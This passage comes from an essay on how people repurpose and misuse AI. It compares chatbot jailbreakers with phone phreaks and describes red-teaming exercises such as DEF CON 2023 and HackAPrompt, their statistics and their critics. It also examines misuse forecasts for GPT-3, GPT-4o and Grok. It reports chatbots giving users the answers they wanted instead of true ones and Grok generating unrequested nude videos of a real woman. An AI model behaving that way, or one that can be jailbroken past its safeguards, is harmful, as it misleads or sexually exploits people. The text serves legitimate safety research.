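The six questions used for the telephone, the farm car and Minitel also make these groups easier to compare.

| | Phone phreaks | iPhone jailbreakers | Chatbot jailbreakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected use | Dial, talk and pay | Run software that Apple approved | Ask for things within the developer's rules |
| What users did | Explored the network and made free calls | Installed other software and changed networks | Sought refused answers, for fun, as a test or for information |
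| Who found it | Students and hobbyists, many of them blind | A few skilled programmers | People in many kinds of job |
| How it spread | AT&T's publications, a magazine article in 1971, newsletters | Ready-made tools; over a million users by 2010 | Screenshots and blogs; about a quarter of regular British users had tried by mid-2024 |
| Company response | Monitored calls, prosecuted, improved equipment | Opposed it in law, corrected software, hired a leading jailbreaker | Updated models, learned from public examples, recruited red teamers |
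| Could anyone have foreseen it? | Yes, and AT&T had found a blue box by 1961 | Yes, from the way people used computers | That people would try, yes; what would work, less easily |

Play and status were important in all three. A phreak who got further into the network than anyone else, or a chatbot user with a funny screenshot, needed an audience to get the credit. This helps explain why people gave away discoveries that had taken them days, and it benefits developers, who can follow what is shared. The desire for an audience also influences which discoveries developers see. A trick that makes a chatbot explain how to raise the dead will spread more widely than one that makes it slightly better at forging invoices, although the second may do more harm.

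All three groups also had trouble with publicity. Someone complained to one of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed that writing about jailbreaks would encourage more of them. Draper made much the same complaint about Rosenbaum. They may have been right, since the *Esquire* article attracted newcomers, including Wozniak and Jobs. But without the article, AT&T's customers would have known even less about the weaknesses in the network they were paying for.

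Jailbreakers differ most from earlier hackers in the skill they need. Making a blue box required an understanding of electronics, and very few people could write a tool like Allegra's, whereas chatbot users work in ordinary language. Inie and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which 92 people of varied backgrounds tried to jailbreak language models. Some without technical training succeeded, though participants who rated their own knowledge more highly tended to do better. The interviews and that study date from the early years of chatbots, and developers may have made jailbreaking harder since. Even so, a user who reads a successful example can copy it without building or installing anything.

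Developers can also respond faster than earlier companies could, at least when the model runs on their own computers. AT&T had to replace equipment across the country. In February 2013 people downloaded a new iPhone jailbreak more than seven million times in four days, and Apple took six weeks to issue an update that closed most of the weaknesses. Owners then had to install the update, which jailbreakers had reason to avoid. A company that hosts a chatbot can change it overnight for every user, and users cannot refuse the change. Inie and colleagues found that jailbreaks that worked one day often failed soon afterwards.

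However, a fast correction can be shallow. If the developer blocks only one wording, users can try another, and if it blocks too much, the model will refuse to write a novelist's gory scene. Frequent changes also make old posts less useful as evidence. A collection of jailbreaks from last spring may show a lot about what people wanted to do but very little about whether those jailbreaks still work on the current model.

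Developers lose this advantage with open-weight models, because they publish the numerical values that determine how the model works, and anybody can download and run a copy. They cannot withdraw those copies or force people to update them. The nearest parallel is the phones that Apple's corrections did not reach, but most of those eventually broke or became too old to be useful, whereas people can copy a model indefinitely. If a jailbreak community finds a serious weakness in an open-weight model, the developer can do little more than correct the next version and warn people about the old one.

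The groups also affected companies differently. Phreaks used a paid service without paying, which a prosecutor could call theft. iPhone owners altered phones they had bought. Chatbot users usually pay for the service or use a free version with permission, and they get answers that the developer would prefer not to give. It is therefore harder to say what a harmless chatbot jailbreaker has taken, which may be one reason companies have found it natural to treat such people as unpaid testers.

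### Hobbyists who rebuild games

Some communities repurpose AI without having to defeat a refusal. For years, hobbyists have worked out the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. Source code is the version that programmers write and can read, and companies rarely publish it. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Koebler (2026) lists several reasons people want it: players who race to finish a game look for mistakes they can exploit, others want to run an old game on a new machine or change how it plays, archivists want to recreate code that may be lost, and some people just enjoy the puzzle.

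Rebuilding the code of a moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years. By October 2026 people were using AI models to do most of the work. These models suit the task because a computer can check the rebuilt code against the original game, so the model can keep trying until they match. The request also looks much like ordinary programming, which developers sell these models for, so it need not involve a jailbreak or even a very unusual use. Anyone listing likely unintended uses of a programming assistant should have included rebuilding someone else's program.

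The effect on the hobbyists was harder to predict. On 15 October decomp.dev, a site where they shared tools and tracked their progress, announced that it was closing. Its administrator, known as Encounter, accepted that AI could speed up the work when people guided and checked it, but said it had broken the community. People were taking unfinished projects, completing them with AI and releasing the results without contributing to the original group. Encounter also complained that the site's progress percentages, meant to motivate volunteers, had become a "hollow numbers game".

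VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) also reported complaints about "bad actors" who abused the hobbyists' openly shared code. In November, McClure's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (2026) reported that some groups had given up. Koebler describes a wider trend in which people also use AI to make mostly working copies of expensive office and design software, and the copyright position is unclear.

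Rebuilding a game was so difficult that the volunteers needed each other's different skills, and they earned respect by contributing. Once one person with a subscription could do the work alone, they had less reason to cooperate. Jailbreak communities might also cooperate less if models become good at jailbreaking other models. Jailbreaking would continue, but developers would lose a place where people explain what they are doing.

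### What developers can and cannot learn from these groups

The easiest thing to learn from jailbreak communities is what ordinary users want and cannot get. Cydia, an app store for jailbroken iPhones, showed Apple that users wanted features it later added. Similarly, if many people try to get past the same refusal because they are writing novels, the developer may do better to relax the refusal than to strengthen it. This removes a reason for jailbreaking and makes the remaining attempts more worth examining.

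Developers can also find out quickly when a safeguard fails. Inie and colleagues report that people posted failures within hours each time a big company released a new language model. Few internal teams are as large or as varied as that public, and a company can hire some of its best people. But the most useful contributors may then stop posting. At the time of the interviews, professional red teamers already had an invitation-only Slack group, and smaller developers with nobody in it could not see what was shared there.

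Competitions bring in more attempts but reveal less about motives. In HackAPrompt, a worldwide contest to defeat the instructions given to language models, the goal was almost always to make the model produce one fixed, harmless sentence. This goal makes the results easy to score, but Inie and colleagues ask whether it influenced the strategies people chose. Because the organisers set the goal, a developer can learn from such a contest how people get past a restriction, but almost nothing about what they would do afterwards.

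The main gap in all of this evidence is that enthusiasts reveal little about other people who misuse the same system. Phreaks could have told AT&T a great deal about its network, but little about the bookmakers and even less about the businessman with a false card number. Public jailbreakers are likely to reveal just as little about fraudsters. A swindler who only wants a polite letter needs no jailbreak, and finding out how often misuse involves an attack on the model requires records of misuse.

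*Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reports that discussions on Hack Forums, long the most popular meeting place for people on the lower levels of computer crime, have moved away from technical subjects towards get-rich-quick schemes, fraud and technology that helps people stalk others. A developer could learn there that people want tools for stalking, which it would be unlikely to learn from screenshots on Twitter. But there is no proof that most members are involved in any crime, and people boast, so the forum is better for finding possible misuses than for counting them.

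An abusive husband who wants help reading his wife's messages may not visit even that forum, since he probably doesn't think of himself as a hacker. As with the AirTag, domestic violence charities are likely to know more about men like him, so a developer should give them some of the time it gives to jailbreakers.

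## Red teaming before release: what it can find

Jailbreakers choose their own targets and mostly start work after a product launches. A developer that wants to learn about misuse sooner can appoint a red team before release. The team's findings depend heavily on who its members are and what the developer asks them to do. A security engineer could spend a week trying to break into the voice-copying app's servers and never consider how a jilted husband might misuse a free account.

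### From war games to chatbots

The first red teams criticised their own side's plans to find out what it had taken for granted. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Cold War exercises in which some members of the American forces had to play the Soviet Union. It also mentions a much older version of the role, the devil's advocate, who argued against the Catholic Church's candidates for sainthood.

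In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency began asking independent evaluators to pose as attackers and test its classified computer systems. After the attacks of September 2001, the Defense Department set up permanent teams to challenge consensus opinions. By then, "red teaming" could mean either breaking into a system or questioning the thinking behind it.

AI developers have mostly adopted the first meaning. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, dates Microsoft's AI red team to 2018 and describes three experiments from 2022. Google DeepMind used one language model to write test questions for another, OpenAI asked experts to look for harms in its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot. Singh and colleagues also interviewed 26 people who had organised or taken part in red teaming. They found that organisers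 usually gather some critical people, give them access to the system, invite them to bring out bad behaviour, and analyse the results. Participants nearly always test the system by typing requests.

Will, a cybersecurity practitioner, complained in an interview that much red teaming only checks for ordinary faults that a company should have found anyway. "Red teams are for the stuff you haven't considered," he said. The kind he describes is more useful for anticipating repurposing. Testers can type forbidden requests into the voice app to learn whether it refuses them, but somebody has to question the design to notice that its designers expected people to copy only their own voices.

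### Goals and testers

A developer first has to decide what the red team is looking for. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six exercises, five run by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and one held at a public event. Some had a narrow goal, such as finding risks to national security. More had a broad one, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, because nobody can list everything a model might do wrong.

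Testers with a narrow goal learn a lot about one danger and very little about any other. A broad goal doesn't always produce more variety. In one of Anthropic's exercises, testers with limited time kept going back to the same kinds of harm because those were easy to produce. The voice app's team could reduce this problem by paying testers for each new kind of use they find instead of for each success.

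The choice of testers matters at least as much. Experts can explore their own subject in depth, but companies tend to invite certain kinds of expert. Gillespie and colleagues note that the fifty or more outsiders who helped test OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023 came mainly from cybersecurity and from "trust and safety", the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. People with that background will probably think of scams and stolen data long before padded expense claims.

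Crowds have more varied experience, though they usually get much less time. Crowdworkers in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the companies' exercises lasted six or seven months. None of the six exercises gave a large crowd both open instructions and plenty of time. That combination might well be the best at revealing everyday repurposing, but it would be expensive because experts would still have to judge what the crowd found.

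### Access, time and tasks

Testers may get the finished product or only the model inside it, sometimes without its safeguards. They can use the finished product to find out what a customer can do today, and the model without safeguards to find out what it is capable of, including things that users might get from it later if a refusal fails. For the voice app, a test of the bare model might establish that 15 seconds of speech from a wedding video is enough for a convincing copy, but testers would need the whole product to discover that a stranger with a new account can export that copy within minutes. Neither test would include the person who receives the call, such as a grandmother answering her landline, unless the team called someone like her.

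Majumdar and colleagues think developers pay far too much attention to the model. They want red teams to examine the whole system, from first idea to retirement. At the start, the team would ask whether the project needs AI at all and what new problems it might create. During design, it would ask how people might cheat the system or come to depend on it too much. Testers can ask such questions about a written script before programmers build anything.

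Short test sessions can miss harms that take time to develop. A tester can find out in an hour whether a chatbot will write an insult, but not whether users will become dependent on it. The Minitel user who spent 520 hours online in a month would have looked like any other enthusiast in a short trial.

Organisers also have to choose between fixed and open tasks. If everybody attempts the same task, the organisers can count successes and compare products, but they learn only about uses they had already thought of. In July 2023, participants in a public contest called Adversarial Nibbler looked for innocent-looking requests that made image generators produce harmful pictures. As a compromise, the organisers specified the type of failure but let participants choose the subject. A contest like this can reveal harm to well-meaning users, which a search for clever attacks will probably miss.

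Programs can make many more attempts than people can. Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 research papers on red teaming and related methods, and classed 42 as using AI for large-scale trial and error, typically by having a model write the test requests or judge the answers. But a program that judges answers is trained on examples of harm that people have supplied. DeepMind's program for detecting offensive replies, for instance, could detect only the kinds in an existing collection. Even a very large number of automated attempts could therefore miss a harm that a person would notice at once.

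Researchers are trying to get more variety from such tools. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), for example, concerns red teaming with personas, or invented people. The voice app's developer could invent a controlling husband and have a model write requests he might make. The requests would be more realistic if someone involved knew how such men behave.

### The DEF CON exercise of 2023 and its successors

The best-documented public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested language models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, which is less than two and a half minutes per task for anyone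 who tried them all.

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 17,469 conversations, almost eight per person. Contestants submitted 6,384 of these as successes. The judges accepted 2,702 of those submissions, or 42 per cent, although the slides list the rate as 45 per cent.

Contestants did not spread their efforts evenly:

| Task | Conversations | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
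| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | 13.5% |
| Get a sum wrong | 1,668 | 9.5% |
| Explain how to watch somebody secretly | 1,114 | 6.4% |
| Give false information about citizens' rights | 275 | 1.6% |
| Treat similar questions about a majority and a minority group differently | 191 | 1.1% |

The people with the most points each won a graphics card worth $4,500, so contestants had good reason to prefer a quick success to a slow one. Showing that a model gets a sum wrong takes a moment, whereas showing that it treats two groups unequally takes at least two questions and some thought about whether the answers really differ. The number of conversations about a task is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the task could do.

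ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives success rates for getting chatbots to produce faulty maths (76 per cent), invented geography (61 per cent) and false legal information (45 per cent). These figures describe the chatbots of 2023, and they were hard to interpret even then. People submitted only the conversations they thought had worked, so the rates are much higher than the share of all attempts that succeeded. Some companies also entered research models with little safety training, while others entered systems with extra filters. The published conversations do not identify the company, so readers cannot tell which kind of product was involved in each one.

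One finding did concern ordinary users. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' report, which says that the most successful approaches were hard to tell from normal use. People talk to chatbots more conversationally than they type into search engines, and often mention their preferences or personal circumstances. The chatbot may then give them the answer they wanted instead of a true one, even if they weren't trying to mislead it. None of the 21 tasks covered this, but the organisers noticed it because they read the conversations as well as counting them.

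As in HackAPrompt, though, the organisers set the goals, so the surveillance task could not show how many jealous partners would ask a chatbot how to follow someone.

The 2024 exercise had a quite different design. Its 495 hackers examined a single model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in the US. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains that the hackers concentrated on reporting flaws properly instead of collecting one-off failures. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), people from the model's safety programme decided whether each report justified a change to its documentation. They paid hackers who showed that the public needed a clearer account of the model's purpose, abilities and dangers. This is fairly close to de-scription, since a hacker had to compare what the makers had written with how the model behaved.

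More recent contests have also tested persistence. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with eleven challenges, held in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part. About 98 per cent of participants solved the introductory challenge, but only 34 per cent solved the final one. Developers can use such figures to judge how well a barrier holds against skilled people with time to spare. The number who gave up is also useful, because people with only a passing interest in misuse would presumably give up sooner.

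### The chance of finding a rare use

Suppose that one session in every 100,000 with a new feature involves a particular harmful use. Call this frequency *p*. The chance that one session does not show the use is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* independent sessions all fail to show it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one session shows it is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a use occurs in 1 in 100,000 sessions and testers run 2,000 sessions, they have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing it, so they will probably miss it. If the public then holds 10 million sessions a day, the use will occur about 100 times a day.

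Running more sessions raises the chance of seeing this use, but only slowly. If the 17,469 conversations at DEF CON had been ordinary ones, there would have been a 16 per cent chance that any of them showed it. For a 95 per cent chance, the developer would need about 300,000 conversations.

Red teamers can do much better than this because they look for trouble. If they are 100 times likelier than ordinary users to try the harmful use, *p* rises to 1 in 1,000, and 2,000 sessions have an 86 per cent chance of showing it. This is the strongest mathematical argument for red teaming. But the result depends on several other things about the testers:

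| Who holds the 2,000 sessions | Chance of finding the use |
|---|---|
| People who behave like ordinary users | 2% |
| Testers who are 100 times likelier to try it | 86% |
| The same testers, if they recognise it as a problem only one time in four | 39% |
| Twenty such testers, if each spends 100 sessions repeating a single idea | 2% |
| A team with an even chance of including anyone who could conceive of it | 43% |
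| A team in which nobody could conceive of it | 0% |

Testers have to recognize a harmful result, which can look like a success. Someone trying out an image generator might make a restaurant receipt, admire the lettering and move on without recognizing the potential for harm. Repeated attempts also add little if they are too similar, because the formula counts independent attempts. A hundred versions of one idea are closer to one attempt than to a hundred, so twenty testers who each work this way have made only about twenty attempts.

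When the developer doubts that anyone on the team could conceive of the use, extra sessions add little. If there is a one in two chance that someone could, doubling the sessions to 4,000 raises the chance of finding the use from 43 per cent to 49, and no number of sessions can raise it above 50. If adding a fraud investigator instead raised the chance of having such a person to three in four, the original 2,000 sessions would have a 65 per cent chance of success. The investigator would probably cost less than the extra sessions.

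A clean result also doesn't rule out a use. If 2,000 ordinary sessions show no sign of it, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that it occurs in fewer than about one session in 670. At 10 million sessions a day, it could still occur nearly 15,000 times.

All these frequencies are invented. Before release, a real developer can't measure how common a use will be, or how much more likely its testers are than users to try it. If a red team finds the use, the developer learns that it is possible but not how often it will happen. The formula is better for comparing two test plans than for declaring a product safe.

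### The users whom red teams overlook

Two interview studies suggest that red teams often know very little about the people they are supposed to protect. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming, studied it or worked closely with red teams. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four mentioned tests just before release. Serious findings are hard to act on by then. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that they should let the defending team win.

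Few of these testers drew on any research about users. When Ren and colleagues asked whom they were protecting, the testers gave vague answers, such as teenagers or people who believe things easily. One company put users on its red team, but it chose especially aggressive ones to play the attackers. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and had to check whether the chatbot would repeat them. The expert could have tested every term without finding any misuse that avoided those words.

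Consulting experts did not always solve the problem. A company developing a therapy chatbot got advice from psychologists, whose questionnaires were sound. But users were often confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot sent them the same questions, and many were too impatient for long ones. The psychologists had little experience of patients talking to a machine.

In another project, testers used a weather prediction system to invent disasters, and made the reports entertaining. Managers first thought the reports might attract people to the product on social media, a use the testers had not intended. Later the managers saw the fake disasters as a danger, and they were furious and ordered the testers to stop.

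Seventeen interviews in one country cannot show how common such problems are, and more than half of the interviewees had done red teaming for less than a year. Their distrust of automated tools, which many called inaccurate or unsuited to their work, may also be out of date. But a study of a different group found a similar neglect of users.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of requests or conversations that developers run against a model to see which answers go wrong. Twenty treated red teaming as a search through all possible requests for those that make a model fail. Nineteen studied only single requests and answers, although a conversation can turn harmful gradually. None had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

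Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that the dataset makers tended to overlook the setting, the type of interaction and the particular user. The makers seldom asked who would be at risk, so they wrote and judged requests as though a child, a pensioner and a chemist would use an answer in the same way. The judges' backgrounds also affected the results. One researcher working abroad wasn't sure whether to count questions about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law was different in their home country.

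Ten of the participants reused other people's datasets, mainly because these were available or allowed comparison with earlier work. They also inherited the original makers' ideas of harm. One participant complained that a popular dataset of more than a hundred harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words. Another chose mostly requests for illegal advice because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. A developer could test a new image generator with all these requests and still not learn that it can be used for expense fraud, unless someone had already thought to include that use.

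In a more promising approach, one participant's team collected an online community's discussions of a humanlike social chatbot and read them before sorting what users had done into six types of risk. The method relies on the researchers' judgement and needs a product that people already use, but it can reveal uses that nobody had anticipated.

The sample probably makes the field look worse than it is. Fifteen of the 22 participants were doctoral students, and although the researchers invited sixteen people from industry, only three agreed to take part. Companies may know more about their users than they publish. Even so, one practitioner, Paras, told Singh and colleagues that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users". Another, Grace, pointed out that it is hard even to define a harm without a good idea of what people will use the model for.

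Some public events have started from what people might want to know or do. In the AI Democracy Projects, state and local election officials joined other experts to test how five models answered questions about voting. Election officials have presumably heard the questions that confused voters ask, whereas a hacker would have to imagine them. In Tulsa, Oklahoma, the non-profit SeedAI and a local organisation, Black Tech Street, combined red teaming with trying out practical uses of AI in Black people's lives. Singh and colleagues value such events but observe that companies let the public test systems only after they have built them and made the important choices.

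### Security theatre

Some critics think red teaming reassures people more than it protects them. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, ask whose values the testers apply. They compare red teaming with the early days of social media, when companies relied on their own staff to decide which posts were harmful. Those employees often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. An employee on a red team may overlook the same kinds of harm, and may be unable to speak publicly about the team's findings.

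Gillespie and colleagues also worry about the testers, since looking for disturbing material all day can do psychological damage. This is mainly a question of how companies treat their workers, but it could also affect the findings. Some of the men Ren and colleagues heard about stopped testing for pornography because of what it did to them, and a team that keeps losing people also loses what they have learned. The essay by Gillespie and colleagues argues for studying these problems but doesn't measure how much they distort the results.

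Feffer and colleagues go further and argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", or protection for show. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded, mentioned red teaming eight times. Yet companies used the term for very different activities and often did not say what they had tested. Only three of the six exercises resulted in published examples of specific harmful behaviour. All six exposed problems, but none led a company to withhold its model.

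That last fact is less damning than it sounds. A company may have fixed the worst problems before release, although Feffer and colleagues found that outsiders usually couldn't tell whether it had. They also looked for exercises in published reports and news stories. If a red team had persuaded a company to abandon a model, there would probably have been no report for them to find.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more fundamental objection in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. A persuasive email could be marketing or part of a fraud, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish the two. Most defences against such misuse therefore have to sit outside the model, for example in the software that filters email. Narayanan and Kapoor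 would keep red teaming mainly as an early warning of what attackers may be able to do.

Feffer and colleagues distinguish harms that people dispute, such as hate speech, from harms that are unacceptable in any setting, and they put material for phishing, or fraudulent emails, in the second group. Here they disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor, perhaps without meaning to. But a company that trains its staff to recognise phishing needs realistic examples, so Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right about this case, as they do about the fake receipt.

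Testing a model is still useful, because testers can learn what it can't do without knowing who will use it. If an image generator can't produce legible text, for example, nobody can use it to forge a receipt. Testers can also measure how easily a model produces the few things that no setting would excuse, such as sexual images of children. But they can't distinguish the budgeting teacher from the fraudster by testing the model alone.

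Practitioners mostly defend red teaming on practical grounds. Jasmine, who works on AI safety in industry, told Singh and colleagues that it makes up for the lack of good ways to evaluate models that generate text and images. Pravin, who works on responsible AI, said that what matters in these models' output can't always be reduced to a number, so people have to look at it. Singh and colleagues add that a red team can help an organisation prepare for problems it hasn't met yet. That would be a considerable benefit, but it is hard to check from outside.

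Feffer and colleagues criticise red teaming but concede that, in every exercise they examined, red teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had apparently missed. They want companies to test more carefully and describe their tests better. They propose questions about who was on the team, what its blind spots might be, whether its resources matched a real attacker's, and who must fix what it found. The answers would help an outsider tell a serious test from one done for show. But the questions mostly concern attacks and vulnerabilities, so a company could answer them all without considering how else people might want to use its product.

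### Testing for a future that does not exist yet

Even an excellent red team has to test a product before people use it in everyday life. Salovaara, Oulasvirta and Jacucci (2017) discuss this difficulty in *Evaluation of Prototypes and the Problem of Possible Futures*. Evaluators test a prototype in circumstances they have arranged, but people will use the product in a future that nobody fully knows. The evaluators therefore have to assume a future in which people own and use the product, then imitate a small part of that future. If they do this carelessly, they may study the wrong future, setting or group of users.

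At DEF CON, the organisers gave hackers 50-minute sessions to test chatbots. This was a reasonable way to find out what determined people could get from a chatbot, but the sessions bore little resemblance to confiding in the same chatbot every night for a year.

Suppose the voice app's team wants to know whether a copied voice would fool a relative. With everyone's permission, it arranges for volunteers' relatives to receive calls over the next month, some from the volunteer and some using a copy of the volunteer's voice. The relatives know they are in a study but have never heard a copied voice. If half of them believe the copy, the team has learned something about how people might respond while the app is still new.

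If the app succeeded, it would change the conditions under which it was tested. With millions of users, newspapers would report the first frauds, families might agree on a password, and banks might stop accepting voices as proof of identity. The test would then have overestimated the danger. But somebody might also connect the app to a chatbot and a telephone line, allowing one swindler to make thousands of calls at once, and then the test would have underestimated it. If hardly anybody bought the app, conditions would stay much as they were during the test, but there would also be less misuse.

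The team can't remove this problem, but it can write down its assumptions about the future and test more than one set. For example, before the test it could play half of the relatives a sample of a copied voice and suggest that they agree on a family password. If the copy fools half of the unprepared relatives but only a tenth of the prepared ones, the danger depends heavily on how quickly the public learns about such calls. The team could then put a warning in its launch announcement and, a few months later, survey families to see whether they have a password.

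## Forecasts of misuse checked against what users did

The voice app is hypothetical, so we cannot check its team's concerns against what users did. We can do this for four real products. For each one, someone wrote down an expectation about misuse before most of the misuse happened, and other people later recorded what users did. Three are AI systems: OpenAI's language model GPT-3, its later model GPT-4o, and the image editor in Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The fourth is OxyContin, a painkiller whose maker redesigned it to resist abuse and tested the new version before selling it. None of the four forecasts was simply wrong, but each missed something.

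### GPT-3 and the spammers

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. It had been studying AI misuse since 2018, with particular attention to influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads misleading material while hiding its involvement. It wrote its rules for customers and built its abuse detection systems mainly with dangers of that kind in mind.

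OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compared these fears with nearly two years of use. The company had stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than political deception, including spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

The employees admit that they did not anticipate some of this misuse and underestimated how common the rest would be. They don't say which examples were which, though the two mistakes need different remedies. A team that never thought of medical spam needs people with other experience, while a team that thought of it but ranked it low needs better evidence about what spammers already do. Email advertisements for miracle pills were familiar by 2020, so the employees probably thought of medical spam but ranked it too low. The role-play is harder to classify,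 because researchers knew that language models could produce racist text but may not have foreseen that people would request it as entertainment.

Because OpenAI had ranked these uses too low, it had no clear policy on some kinds of misuse and was slower to deal with them. It also put effort into limiting how much text GPT-3 could produce at once, because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. When it tried allowing longer texts with a small number of customers, it found that the limit had little effect on how often people broke its rules. This is not very surprising, since a spammer needs only a paragraph and a role-player types a few lines at a time. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater danger.

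This is OpenAI's own account, which gives no figures for each kind of misuse and covers only the misuse the company detected. Professionals running false accounts for a government are presumably more careful to avoid detection than pill spammers. OpenAI also reviewed what customers planned to do with GPT-3, which may have kept some propagandists away. If so, the forecast failed partly because OpenAI acted on it. The post is therefore good evidence that spam and role-play were common, but weaker evidence that influence operations were rare. Influence operations do appear in providers' later threat reports, so OpenAI seems to have been more wrong about how they ranked against other misuse than about whether they were a danger.

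### GPT-4o and emotional attachment

In 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's testing and risks, reports that some people in red teaming and other early tests used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The remarks seemed harmless to OpenAI, but it wanted to know what would happen over longer periods and with more varied users. It suspected that a lifelike voice would make people more inclined to treat the model as a person, and thought that a model that stored details about its users might encourage dependence.

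People had been getting attached to simpler machines for decades. *The Media Equation*, a 1996 book by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, described how people treat computers and televisions like real people, and a 2009 journal article discussed love and the Tamagotchi, an electronic toy pet. OpenAI's testers had thus seen an early sign of a well-known tendency. The company had recorded it, but released the model before working out how many users would be affected or how badly.

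That autumn OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. They also recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI had not previously studied emotional attachment among its users. One researcher described the project as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find". The resulting paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), cites both the book and the Tamagotchi article.

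The results surprised the researchers. Voice made no difference, although the system card had singled it out. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and their conversations had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. But a developer that had responded to the forecast by monitoring only voice conversations would have missed the heavy users who typed.

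In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's standard model, and some users grieved. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collects reactions in Japanese and English. One Japanese user compared the old model to a friend and had cried all morning, while some English speakers only complained that the new one reasoned badly. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the campaign to bring GPT-4o back, quotes a user whose companion, Rui, seemed to them to exist only in that model. Another credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. These users had turned a general assistant into a companion without breaking any rules or bypassing any safeguards, and they were hurt when it was withdrawn. OpenAI's testers had not considered withdrawal when they wrote about emotional reliance.

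Posts under a protest hashtag can show how strong an attachment gets, but not how common it is. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15 per cent of users had conversations indicating heightened emotional attachment in a given week, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. It gave the same figure for conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so each figure represents roughly 1.2 million people. The estimates depend on OpenAI's own definitions and on how well it can detect such conversations, which it said is hard to do. A weekly rate also understates how many people become attached at some point.

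By the formula for rare uses, a trial with 2,000 ordinary users would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one attached person in a given week at this rate. But it would include only three on average, too few to tell a passing fondness from a problem. Attachment also takes time to grow, so the real chance would be lower in a short trial of a new model.

OpenAI has since tried to reduce the harm. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts and cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI's earlier *Helping people when they need it most* described GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance, but said the company still had to strengthen safeguards in long conversations, where one would expect attachment to develop. The number of people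 exposed also keeps growing. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that two-thirds of adults use them too.

### Grok and the warning of August 2025

On 4 August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" option that could produce nudity. The next day a journalist at The Verge reported that the first time she used it, it made topless videos of Taylor Swift that she had not requested. On 14 August fifteen consumer, privacy and children's groups wrote to American law enforcement authorities. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), noted that the Spicy option did not yet work on real photos that users uploaded. It said xAI could remove this limit at any moment, and predicted that doing so would "unleash a torrent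 of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

An even earlier sign came in May 2025, when 404 Media reported that Grok would remove women's clothes from images in public on X, Musk's social network. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, lists the report in its bibliography.

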